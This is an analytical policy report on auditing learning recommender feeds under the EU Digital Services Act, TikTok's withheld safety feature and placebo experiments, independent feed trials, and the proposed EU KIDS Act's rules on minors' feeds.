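The platform hires and pays the auditor, as Google (2025) notes in its audit implementation report. The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Auditors must be independent of the platform, but a firm that wants next year's contract has some reason to be lenient. Meta also pays for the audits under its American settlement, but the states have a say in choosing the auditor.

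The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024). The auditor must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", meaning high but not absolute, and give one of three conclusions on each duty:

- Positive: the platform complied.
- Positive with comments: the platform complied, but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the platform's benchmarks.
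- Negative: the platform did not comply.

An auditor who cannot reach that level of assurance must explain why. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that breaks one reporting rule gets the same overall opinion as one that ignores half its duties. The conclusions on individual duties are much more informative.

The auditor must always analyse evidence about how a platform's recommender systems comply, but has to test the systems, by measurement or experiment, only if it has reasonable doubts or thinks a test necessary. Warnings from the Commission or from the EU's board of national regulators count as grounds for doubt. That board (European Board for Digital Services, 2026) published its second report on systemic risks on 1 July, so any warning in it that applies to a platform's feed should lead the platform's next auditor to run tests.

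Several of the rules suit a feed that learns. When auditors use samples, they must consider changes to the service during the year, personalisation, and groups such as minors. To judge a safeguard, they must compare how the company handled the risk before and after introducing it. They can demand data, testing environments and interviews with staff, and the company must hand over its past and current measurements. An auditor of TikTok could therefore ask how many teenagers had feeds dominated by one sensitive topic before and after the company adjusted dispersion.

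The main weakness is that auditors derive their criteria from benchmarks the company supplies. Suppose a platform's benchmark for limiting repetitive recommendations is that a team reviews the settings every quarter. The auditor can confirm that all four reviews took place without learning whether anyone saw fewer dieting videos. The auditor may criticise the benchmark, but the platform can still receive a "positive with comments" opinion.

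### The first audits of TikTok, YouTube and Meta

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2024 audit reports on TikTok, which KPMG audited, and on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, which EY audited. Both firms followed a general assurance standard whose techniques come from financial auditing: inspecting documents, watching a procedure, questioning staff, asking outsiders for confirmation and repeating a procedure independently. These techniques establish that a control works at the time the auditor examines it. That is usually enough for a company's accounts, where a control that works today will keep working unless someone changes it.

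The difficulty appears in the auditors' work on Article 27(3), which requires a platform with several recommender options to let users choose between them at any time.

| Platform | What the auditor reported |
|---|---|
| YouTube | Recommendations changed after the auditor changed the options |
| Facebook and Instagram | Users could easily find and change the options |
| TikTok | The auditor could not determine whether the options had worked properly throughout the period |

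The check in Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024) came closest to testing an effect, but Solarova and colleagues note that the auditors did not measure its size. A comparison just before and after a click also cannot show how long the effect lasts, so a "not interested" button whose effect wears off after 11 videos, as in the earlier example, would pass this check.

KPMG reported that it "could not obtain sufficient evidence to assess all the changes" to TikTok's recommender systems during the year. This is the most realistic statement in the four reports, since any auditor of a constantly retrained model faces the same difficulty. Yet Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok's auditors gave negative conclusions where they admitted such limits, while the other platforms' auditors gave positive ones despite comparable problems. An auditor who asks harder questions can therefore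 make a platform look worse than its competitors.

Auditors gave no opinion on whether TikTok, Facebook and Instagram had complied with Articles 34 and 35, which require platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. Meta (2024) announced that over 90% of the conclusions in its audit showed full compliance, but that figure does not show whether it complied with these two articles, which matter most for cumulative harm.

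For the other platforms, Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether the company had a documented process and had linked each risk to a safeguard. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for example, recommended clearer policies on when a new function needs a risk assessment before launch. They did not decide whether any particular launch had needed one, which left open what counts as a "critical impact".

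Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that auditors in the first round were reluctant to interpret the law or to assess the risks of recommender systems in any depth. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* adds that platforms and auditors defined key terms inconsistently, so the results depend partly on which firm did the work. All these reviewers saw only the public reports, and confidential annexes may describe more testing. But none of the audit methods the reviewers describe involved following accounts or users for weeks to see how their feeds developed.

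### No opinion during an investigation

The auditors withheld their opinions on Articles 34 and 35 because the Commission was already investigating the platforms. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG had advised them to do so in many such cases, reasoning that the Commission might have important evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that the auditors also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel doubts that the practice has a sound legal basis.

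The auditors' concern is understandable, but auditors rarely have all the evidence, and the rules require only reasonable assurance. Withholding an opinion while a case is open also removes the audit where it would be most useful. If the TikTok case lasts until 2028 and the auditors keep following the advice, at least four yearly audits will include no opinion on whether dispersion works.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative conclusions on parts of Articles 34 and 35, partly because X had not properly assessed how its recommender system influenced systemic risks. X also claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, but never gave it to FTI. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these articles, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired a different firm, BDO, for the next audit.

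BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers August 2024 to June 2025. BDO reached no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation, including the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. For this reason, it gave X a negative overall opinion instead of "positive with comments". This is odd because the Commission's rules reserve a negative overall opinion for platforms with at least one negative conclusion, and X had none. A reader who sees only the overall opinion could think BDO had found X in breach.

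BDO also warned that risk assessments often describe a single point in time and "may not capture the dynamic nature of risks". It presented this as an inherent limitation of the work, but for a feed that keeps learning, how risks change over time is arguably the main thing an auditor needs to check.

### Better results in the second round

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares 23 reports from the second round. KPMG audits platforms itself, so it has an interest in presenting the system as sound, but its figures show clearly where auditors are least certain:

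| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the feed's main parameters (Article 27(1)) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer a feed without profiling (Article 38) | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Assess systemic risks (Article 34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks (Article 35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

A year earlier, between 13% and 25% of the conclusions on the recommender provisions had been negative. The results have improved, but they are a poor measure of cumulative harm, because a platform can comply by publishing an explanation and adding a setting. Auditors still found that many platforms did not explain how they weigh the parameters. This omission matters because a user who learns that a feed considers both watch time and "not interested" still does not know which counts for more.

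On systemic risks, the auditors mostly asked for better documentation, particularly of how companies assess new products. KPMG also noticed that companies often failed to link their safeguards to anything measurable. In a separate review of risk assessments, the campaign groups Liberties and EPD found long lists of safeguards with no analysis of what would have happened without them and no baseline figures, which an auditor needs to compare the risk before and after a safeguard.

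Auditors can choose to judge a platform's design. One audit reached a negative conclusion under Article 25, which prohibits manipulative interfaces, because of the platform's infinite scroll and time-limited offers. KPMG expects the Commission's 2025 guidelines on minors to become the main benchmark for Article 28, starting with the 2025–2026 audits. Auditors would then rely less on benchmarks written by the companies, at least for the protection of children.

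### Four ways to test a feed over time

The simplest method for an outsider is a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers run artificial accounts and record what the recommender shows them. Since the researchers control each account's activity, they can create two accounts that differ in only one respect. Srba (2026), for example, describes an audit of commercial content on TikTok that paired minors' accounts with adult accounts that had the same interests. To study rabbit holes, an auditor could give two accounts the same age and use only one to linger on dieting videos.

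Such accounts can also reveal when a platform gives false information. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who relied on TikTok's explanations would have misunderstood how the feed worked.

A sock-puppet audit measures different things depending on when its accounts are created. If one account runs for three months and its feed narrows, most of the change probably comes from the account's growing profile. To find out whether retraining has made the feed worse, an auditor should create new accounts in January and again in June and have them behave identically. Even then, creators may have uploaded more dieting videos by June, so the auditor also needs to track which videos are available. Because the accounts are run by software, which has no tastes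 or moods, the audit cannot detect a shift in real users' preferences or an illness among them.

Data donation can reveal more about real people. EU data protection law entitles users to a copy of their personal data, so volunteers can give researchers their viewing histories. A history may cover years, so researchers can see when a feed began to narrow, and they can ask donors about their sleep or mood. But volunteers may differ from other users, and someone who left the app because it made her ill is unlikely to take part. A record of what people watched may also omit what they were offered and skipped. If a donor's feed and interests changed together, researchers cannot tell from her history alone which caused the other.

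Platform logs solve some of these problems because they cover every user and can include skipped videos and the model version in use. Auditors have a right to this data, but they depend on the company having kept the logs and handing over all of them. Logs also cannot show what a teenager's feed would have looked like under a different design, unless the company randomly varied the design for some users.

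Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, propose to measure how much control users have over their feeds. They start from an existing metric called reachability. In simplified notation, a user's reachability for a video is

max P(the feed recommends the video next | do(user's feedback))

where "do" means that the auditor sets the feedback instead of merely observing it, and "max" means that the auditor looks for the feedback that works best. Earlier versions of the metric considered only the next recommendation. Sharma and colleagues extend it over several steps, so that each response affects the following recommendations, which the user can then respond to in turn.

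A girl whose feed is 90% dieting videos might prefer to see woodworking. If even the best possible responses to her next 50 videos would raise the chance of a woodworking video from 1% to only 3%, she has little control over her feed, even though its "not interested" button works exactly as described. Control can also be measured retrospectively, by how different her feed would be today if she had responded differently in the past. A second metric, stability, measures how far other users can alter her recommendations by changing their own behaviour.

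An auditor can calculate these metrics from inside the system or by testing it from outside. In the researchers' experiments, a simple, widely used type of recommender gave users more reachability but less stability than a neural network that uses the order of past behaviour. A design can therefore give people more control over their own feeds while leaving those feeds more exposed to other people's behaviour.

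Reachability's main limitation for cumulative harm is that it assumes a user who wants different recommendations and knows the best way to get them. Real users would do worse than the maximum it measures. A girl with an eating disorder may not try to change her recommendations at all, and high reachability could even help her find more dieting videos.

### How many accounts an audit needs

Slow changes are hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose dieting videos make up 10% of what a certain kind of test account sees in one year and 12% in the next. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If every video were independent of the others, the number needed in each year would be

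n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / (0.12 − 0.10)² ≈ 3,840

Videos in the same feed are not independent, though, because an account that has received one dieting video is more likely to receive another. A moderate correlation of 0.05 between videos in the same account has a large effect. With 200 videos per account, the auditor must multiply the sample by

1 + (200 − 1) × 0.05 = 10.95

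which gives about 42,000 videos, or 210 accounts, in each year. The two years together require 84,000 videos, about four times as many as the Commission examined in its TikTok case.

Running each account for longer helps surprisingly little:

| Videos per account | Videos needed per year | Accounts needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7,500 | 374 |
| 200 | 42,000 | 210 |
| 1,000 | 196,000 | 196 |

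The auditor needs at least 192 artificial accounts, however long they run. This affects the audit's budget because platforms try to detect and block such accounts, and creating 200 convincing ones is much harder than letting 20 run overnight.

Large changes are far easier to find. The auditor needs only 11 accounts per year, with 200 videos each, to detect a rise from 10% to 20%. This helps explain why small tests can find rabbit holes that escalate quickly within hours, while gradual deterioration may go unnoticed.

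An auditor with a limited budget can detect gradual change better by keeping old results. With 50 accounts a year, the auditor has only about a 28% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 12%. If the share keeps growing by a fifth each year, it will pass 20% after four years. Comparing each year only with the one before could miss several of these rises, but comparing the fourth year with the original baseline would almost certainly reveal the change. For this to work, the accounts must behave the same way every year, even if the platform changes auditors.

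### Data for outside researchers

Researchers can also run such tests. Article 40 of the DSA gives them two ways to get data from the largest platforms. One covers public data, which Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* explains as data visible on the platform, such as the number of likes on a post. The other covers internal data, for which researchers need a national regulator's approval and must be studying systemic risks or the measures against them. The platform can ask the regulator to amend a request if it does not have the data or if disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets.

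The second route is more useful for studying cumulative harm. Public data can show that a dieting video has a million likes, but not that one girl received 40 such videos in a day. A researcher with access to internal data could ask what share of anonymised teenagers' feeds covered sensitive topics each week, and when the platform made major changes to the model.

This route opened only on 29 October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules came into force. KPMG found that no researcher had made a request during the preceding audit year. Auditors treated the provisions as inapplicable to about half the platforms. For the rest, they gave mostly positive conclusions about procedures that nobody had yet used. The audits for 2025–2026 are the first to cover the new rules.

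Researchers have had trouble getting access to public data. Five days before the new rules took effect, the European Commission announced its preliminary finding that neither TikTok nor Meta gave researchers adequate access to this data (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Access also varies by region. The Brazilian research group NetLab UFRJ could extract public posts through TikTok's research interface in the EU but not in Brazil. Even in the EU, researchers have to write their own software to extract posts, because TikTok offers no graphical tool.

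### Risk scenarios and Reward Reports

Audits would be more useful for a feed that keeps learning if auditors began with a concrete scenario of how someone might be harmed. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023), published by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, proposes this approach in four steps: understand the platform and decide whom to involve, define and rank the scenarios, choose measurements, and evaluate the results in a report that others can reproduce.

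In one example, a young adult in a personal crisis receives excessive amounts of content about self-harm from a social media timeline, and the crisis gets worse. An auditor can use sock puppets or logs to test whether the timeline shows too much of this content, but needs surveys or health data to test whether the crisis gets worse. The scenario turns a phrase such as "risks to mental well-being" into a question that an audit can answer, namely how much of this content users like these receive and for how long. Repeating the same scenario every year would also give auditors the baseline they need to detect slow change.

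With this approach, auditors can test only a few scenarios and may choose the wrong ones. The think tank now called interface had to narrow *TikTok's impact on consumer rights* in this way, to 18- to 25-year-olds in Germany. A study that leaves out minors, even for good practical reasons, provides no evidence about them. A platform could also improve its results in the published scenarios while neglecting other harms. Auditors could reduce this risk by keeping some scenarios the same and changing others each year.

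The second proposal addresses the lack of a usable record of changes, a problem KPMG could not overcome at TikTok. In 2022 Thomas Gilbert and colleagues proposed Reward Reports, documents in which the developers of a learning system record what it optimises, why they chose that goal, which effects they expect and how they will check for them. The developers update the report whenever they change the system or learn more about its effects, so it becomes a history of the system, unlike a risk assessment that the company writes afresh each year.

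Facebook's weighting of emoji reactions shows what such a record might contain. Meßmer and Degeling recount that Facebook added the reactions in 2016 and came to count each of them five times as much as a like. Critics blamed this weighting for spreading misinformation and violent content, and the company eventually reversed it. A Reward Report would have listed the new weight, the reason for it and the effects the company was watching for. An auditor could then have compared people's feeds before and after the change, instead of trying to infer the change from the feeds alone.

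A model that retrains every few minutes changes too often for a report to usefully describe each update. The report would have to cover the goal, the weights, the safeguards and the rules for retraining, with automatic measurements to detect drift between reports. It would also depend on the company's honesty, and the company might keep it vague for fear of lawsuits.

No regulator appears to have adopted either proposal as a requirement. The Commission completed its audit rules eight months after Meßmer and Degeling published their proposal. It told auditors to check whether and how a company has tested its assumptions with the groups most at risk, which is close to the idea of a scenario, but it largely let auditors choose their methods. The nearest equivalent to a Reward Report is the DSA's duty to keep the documents behind each risk assessment for at least three years, but a company can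 fulfil that duty without recording when it changed the weights in its feed.

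## TikTok's withheld safety feature and other experiments on live feeds

The best way to find out how changes to a feed affect its users is a randomised trial, in which a company changes the feed for a randomly chosen group of users and compares them with the rest. Even a complete record of the changes would not show these effects.

Random assignment matters because some teenagers who watch many sad videos were already depressed, and the feed adjusted to what they watched. If researchers find that these teenagers are unhappier than others, they cannot tell how much the feed contributed. If the groups are large, random assignment puts about the same proportion of depressed teenagers in each, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the feed.

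An experiment also has to run long enough to detect harm that builds up slowly. In the earlier example, a topic grew from 5% of a feed to 90%. Suppose each round of learning takes a day and a safeguard caps the topic at 15%. The cap would change nothing for the first six days, so a five-day test would show no benefit. By day 28, the topic would fill 90% of a feed without the cap and 15% of a feed with it, and any effect on health might take much longer to appear.

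Companies sometimes keep a holdout group of users on the old version for months after a change. This is harmless for a new button colour, but withholding a safeguard leaves those users exposed to the danger it is meant to reduce.

### The safeguard that TikTok withheld

TikTok's *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (December 2021) told users that the company was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could be harmful when viewed repeatedly. It did not disclose that about 10% of US users, or some 15 million people, would not get the protection.

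The public learned of this holdout group in August 2026, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported on a confidential TikTok document that a court had sealed. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the test ran for up to a year and measured whether the safer feed was less "sticky". TikTok called its choice "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics, in a passage quoted in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* (Carville, 2026).

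The holdout group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from Bayport, New York. TikTok randomly selected his account on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide the following month. The company reviewed his account in March 2023, after Businessweek asked about teenagers' safety. The reviewers found that he had viewed 7,563 videos in his last two weeks. About 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles but did not break TikTok's rules, while almost 10% broke them. They noted that TikTok's measures against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design".

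He watched about 540 videos a day, and roughly 390 of them were on these permitted themes. Perfect moderation would have removed only the prohibited videos, so he would still have seen those 390.

The review describes what one boy saw, and nobody can know what he would have seen in the other group, so it does not show that the safeguard would have saved him. If the safeguard was as ineffective as Commission officials now consider dispersion to be, his feed might have been much the same with it.

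TikTok told Businessweek that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and expressed sympathy for any family that had suffered such a loss. It also stressed its work to remove content that breaks its rules, which does not address the concern about the 73%.

Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal called the decision to withhold the safeguard "depraved" in a letter of 19 August (U.S. Senate, 2026). They accepted that companies commonly test whether a feature is effective, but objected that TikTok had seemed fixated on engagement and had included minors. They asked TikTok to answer 13 sets of questions by 1 September, including whether it had assessed the risks beforehand, whether it had considered leaving minors out and whether it was still running similar tests on minors.

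They also asked how the two groups' exposure to harmful content had differed, which is the most scientifically useful question. If TikTok measured only engagement, it withheld the safeguard from millions of people without learning whether it worked.

### Withheld or switched off?

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued TikTok in 2024 and added the experiment to her complaint in August 2026. She alleges that TikTok gave the holdout group an experience that was "less safe by design", according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026). In a court filing, TikTok confirmed that it runs tests in which some users may have "continued to receive the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them.

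The two sides are using different baselines. The holdout group's feed may have been no worse than the feed of 2020, but if the safeguard worked, it was worse than the feed that 90% of users had by 2022. If Nasca's account already had the safeguard before 25 January, TikTok took a protection away from him instead of delaying it, and a court would probably judge that more harshly.

TikTok might defend the test by saying that it did not yet know whether the safeguard would help. *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See* counters that Google usually tries uncertain features on a small group first, so giving this one to 90% of users suggests that TikTok already expected it to help. That seems likely, but sensible safeguards can fail. The bedtime videos on the Chinese app, for example, increased the late-night use they were meant to reduce, and the platform discovered this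 only because it had a comparison group.

### The alleged placebo controls

New York's amended complaint, which a judge ordered unsealed, also alleges that TikTok experimented with "Algo Refresh", a tool that lets users reset their recommendations (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). The state alleges that in 2023 TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of users, including teenagers and children, a version that did nothing. These users allegedly believed they had activated the tool, but their feeds did not change. TikTok allegedly compared them with users whose refresh worked, to study the effects on time spent on the site and advertising revenue.

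According to the complaint, a product manager warned colleagues in an internal chat that users might find the test misleading. The manager wrote that the feature was about transparency and control, and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that". TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests features to understand how they work in the real world. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

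A placebo can be scientifically useful because people who press a refresh button may already have decided to use the app differently, and that decision, rather than the new recommendations, may explain a later change in their behaviour. But according to New York, TikTok's users, unlike patients in a drug trial, had not agreed beforehand that they might receive a placebo. Some may have stopped looking for another way to change their feeds because they thought the button worked.

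TikTok could have learned much the same without deceiving anyone. It could have shown a prominent reminder about the refresh tool to a random half of its users and compared everyone who got the reminder with everyone who did not. The tool would have worked for all users, although the experiment would have needed more people because many would ignore the reminder.

New York is suing TikTok under consumer protection law, as Judge Anar Rathod Patel explained in an order on the disclosure of documents in *People v TikTok Inc* (Rathod Patel, 2026). The state can therefore focus on what TikTok told users, without proving that the feed made a particular child ill. This law applies more readily to a false confirmation that a control has worked than to a missing safeguard that users had never heard of, although the 2021 announcement may have led people to think they were protected.

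The state wants a penalty of $5,000 for each violation and the profits from advertising to young New Yorkers. TikTok's tests could help estimate part of those profits. If users with the dummy button brought in 50 cents more in advertising than users with the real one, for example, the state could use the difference to estimate what TikTok gained by disabling the control. In March, Rathod Patel ordered TikTok and ByteDance to hand over financial records and board papers, partly because the court needs them to set any penalty.

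### Experiments as evidence against the company

A holdout group is unusually damaging evidence in court. It suggests that the company knew of a danger and had a possible remedy, and it identifies the users who did not get the remedy. American courts generally do not let claimants use a later safety improvement to prove that an earlier version was defective, since companies might otherwise hesitate to improve their products. This rule would probably apply to someone harmed by TikTok's feed in 2020, but not to someone harmed in the holdout group in 2022, because the improvement already existed by then.

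The results of a trial may not be enough for an individual claimant, because she still has to prove specific causation. In the invented trial of dispersion described earlier, the safeguard prevented 600 of 2,000 cases of heavy exposure, assuming that it made nobody's feed worse. A heavily exposed girl in the holdout group could then show only a 30% chance that the safeguard would have protected her, below the "more likely than not" standard that civil courts usually require. A regulator deciding whether the safeguard works for the public would not have to show that it would have protected any particular person.

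TikTok would have had less to explain if it had given the safeguard to everyone without measuring its effects. It would also have avoided this scandal by never developing the safeguard, but then no users would have had it. If courts and legislators punish companies simply for having a holdout group, companies will prefer untested safeguards, and regulators will have to rely on figures such as removal counts.

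Blackburn argues that the Kids Online Safety Act, which she wrote with Blumenthal, would help prevent such experiments. The bill would require companies to take reasonable care to prevent mental health harms to minors. A Senate committee approved it on 5 August, but a related bill that the House passed in June omits this duty of care. Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, thought the Senate's bill was unlikely to pass during the current session. A duty of care could deter careful tests as well as reckless ones unless regulators explain what a careful test looks like.

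### Consent and ethical review

Medical researchers normally need an ethics committee's approval and participants' informed consent. US rules on research with human subjects mainly cover work that the federal government funds or regulates, so a private company can usually test its feed under its ordinary terms of service. The best-known example is Facebook's January 2012 experiment, which Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) described in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For a week, Facebook showed 689,003 people fewer positive or fewer negative posts to see whether their own posts changed. The effects were tiny, but many people were angry that Facebook had not asked participants for consent.

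Asking for specific consent would make some trials less reliable, because volunteers may differ from other users and may behave differently once they know what the company is testing. A general notice and a way to opt out would probably be enough for a change of layout. A company that withholds protection against a danger it has identified has a much weaker case for proceeding without consent, particularly if the users are children, who cannot consent themselves.

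A company could first test the safeguard on consenting adults. If it worked, the company could give every minor either a mild or a strict version and learn which to keep.

An ethics committee should also ask how many people the trial needs. If the comparison group is very large, the formula used earlier for test accounts becomes roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where n is the number of people in the holdout group, p is the share of them with the outcome and d is the difference to detect. The answer varies enormously with what the company wants to measure, as these invented figures show:

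| Outcome | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Holdout users needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive topics dominate a teenager's feed | 2% | 1.4% | 4,300 |
| A user opens the app on a given day | 50% | 49.9% | 2 million |
| A user suffers a rare, severe harm within a year | 10 in 100,000 | 9 in 100,000 | 7.9 million |

A test on a few thousand people could show whether a safeguard breaks up repetitive feeds, but detecting a very small loss of daily users takes millions. A study of rare, severe harm might also need millions, but a company that seriously expects such harm should not withhold the safeguard from anyone.

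### Stopping rules and publication

Before a medical trial begins, researchers decide what results would make them stop it early. An independent board usually checks the data, since the people running the trial may want to continue. Early checks need a stricter threshold than a single final check would, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If a safeguard has no effect and the board tests for a difference ten times, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, it will get at least one false alarm about 19% of the time.

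A rule based on group averages would have done little to protect Nasca, who died within weeks of entering the test. A careful trial also needs a stopping rule for individuals. TikTok's software presumably had to recognise sad videos to break up runs of them. The company could have used the same information to turn the safeguard on for anyone whose feed passed a limit, such as 30% sad videos over three days. It would still have learned something about the safeguard by counting how many people in each group reached the limit.

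Medical researchers also register many trials before they start, which makes it harder to hide unwelcome results. No comparable register covers experiments on feeds. The senators asked for a list of every US experiment since 2019 in which TikTok withheld a protection, information that such a register would already have recorded. Legislators could require companies to register these trials and publish the results. In return, the law could limit punitive damages for a company that had outside approval and followed its stopping rules. Full immunity would go too far, because injured users could not recover damages from the company.

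### Independent trials

Researchers outside the companies have found ways to run trials on volunteers. The main recent trials concern adults' political views, so they offer only indirect evidence about teenagers' mental health.

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Naijia Liu and colleagues built a website that resembled YouTube and used its real videos and recommendations. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, making some recommendations politically balanced and others slanted to imitate filter bubbles and rabbit holes. Even heavy-handed changes had little effect on people's opinions about policy. The researchers concluded that the burden of proof now lies with those who blame recommendations for polarisation.

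That conclusion is reasonable for brief exposure. But the experiments used just over 130,000 altered recommendations, or about 15 per person, far fewer than a short-video app can show someone in a day. They provide little evidence about the effects of a feed that someone has used for years.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on the real feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for ten days. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved these posts up for some participants and down for others. Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party and those who saw more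 felt colder, in each case by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale.

The effect is small, but it appeared within ten days, and the researchers changed only the order of posts. Their method shows that outsiders can test a ranking without the platform's cooperation, but it cannot be used on the phone app or change what the platform's models learn to optimise.

### When switching the feed off does not undo it

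The longest of these trials lasted seven weeks. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active US users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and became more conservative on several current issues. For instance, they were about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues Republicans stress. Their party loyalties and feelings towards the other party did not change significantly.

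Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following them after the switch, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feeds.

The researchers chose at random who would switch feeds, but not which feed people were using when the trial began, which weakens the comparison between the two directions. People who had already chosen the chronological feed may have been more sensitive to a change than other users. Still, the lasting changes in whom people followed make the researchers' explanation plausible.

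The result also changes how one should interpret earlier trials in which researchers turned an algorithm off. In a study around the 2020 election, some Facebook and Instagram users received chronological feeds for three months, and their political attitudes barely changed. The algorithm may have already influenced those attitudes, and three months without it may not have reversed the effect. Many readers instead took the study as evidence that the algorithm had little influence.

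This is a problem for remedies that rely on an optional chronological feed, such as the one in Meta's settlement. Suppose a girl follows 40 accounts, including 25 about dieting that she found through the personalised feed. If she switches to the chronological feed, most of the accounts in it will still be about dieting. A better remedy would also offer to review the accounts she follows or remove those she found through recommendations.

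### Years of use and effects between users

Seven weeks is less than a twentieth of the three years in Mara's case, and there is no safe way to extrapolate from one to the other. An effect of 1 point after seven weeks could disappear, stay at 1 point if people get used to the feed, or reach 22 points after three years if it keeps growing at the same rate. A short trial of adults also cannot show how a feed affects someone who uses it from age 9 to 15, because the child is developing at the same time.

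A holdout group lasting several years would help but would have its own problems. People who feel worse may leave the app, which would make the remaining users look healthier than the original group. Others may open second accounts or spend more time on rival apps. The company would also have retrained its models thousands of times, so the trial would measure the average effect of many different feeds.

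Effects that spread between users are harder still to detect. Teenagers send each other videos, so those with a safeguard may still receive dieting videos from friends without it. Suppose the feed shows each teenager 40 such videos a day without the safeguard and 20 with it, and friends pass on a quarter of all those they see. If both groups in a trial have the same mix of friends, they receive the same number from them, so the measured difference is 20 videos a day. But each teenager would see about 53 videos a day if nobody had the safeguard (40 / (1 − 0.25)), and about 27 if everybody had it. The full benefit is a reduction of nearly 27 videos a day, a third more than the trial measured.

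A company could reduce this error by assigning whole towns at random, since most of a teenager's friends live nearby. It would need many towns, because 50 towns provide far fewer independent comparisons than 50,000 people. It would also have to train a separate model for each set of towns, because with a shared model, what teenagers watch in one town would still affect recommendations in all the others.

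## The proposed EU KIDS Act and other rules on what a feed may optimise

A randomised trial can show what a ranking does to users, but the company still chooses what the ranking optimises for. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would restrict that choice for users under 18. The Commission wants TikTok to rely less on how long people watch and more on what they say they want. The proposal would make this a general rule for minors' feeds.

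### The rules on feeds and compulsive use

Article 10 deals with recommender systems. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, lists four duties that platforms would have towards minors:

- Give priority and "primary weight" to preferences that users have stated explicitly.
- Switch off by default any recommendations driven by implicit engagement signals from a minor's behaviour, such as watch time.
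- Use no personal data from outside the service.
- Suggest nothing that puts a minor's privacy, safety or security at risk, including when the risk comes from repeated encounters.

Platforms would also have to evaluate their systems by quality, safety and mental health outcomes. The duty to turn off engagement-based recommendations by default is weaker than a ban, because "by default" implies that someone can turn them back on. If minors can do this themselves, a 15-year-old who gets a weekly prompt to "improve your feed" will probably agree eventually.

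Article 9 covers the rest of the design. It would bar social media and video platforms from using any design or practice that is meant to make minors use them compulsively or too much, or is likely to do so (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). Examples include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back, and rewards that users lose if they stay away. Because a likely effect is enough, a regulator would not have to prove what the company intended or show that a child had become ill.

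The Commission already recommended much of this in its 2025 guidelines on minors. The Knight-Georgetown Institute considers them the first regulatory framework to distinguish implicit engagement signals from explicit input. But the guidelines do not bind platforms. They also contain an exception that, according to A&L Goodbody's *Protection of minors on online platforms DSA Guidelines*, lets a platform rely on watch time and click-through rates if it has assessed whether doing so is in minors' best interests. Article 10 apparently replaces this exception with the default.

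The proposal concentrates on design partly for constitutional reasons. Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that member states have traditionally judged media content for young people, whereas the EU can base rules on design on its power over the internal market. The duty on repeated encounters is harder to classify purely as a design rule, because someone has to decide which content becomes risky when a child sees a lot of it.

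### Who counts as a minor and who enforces the rules

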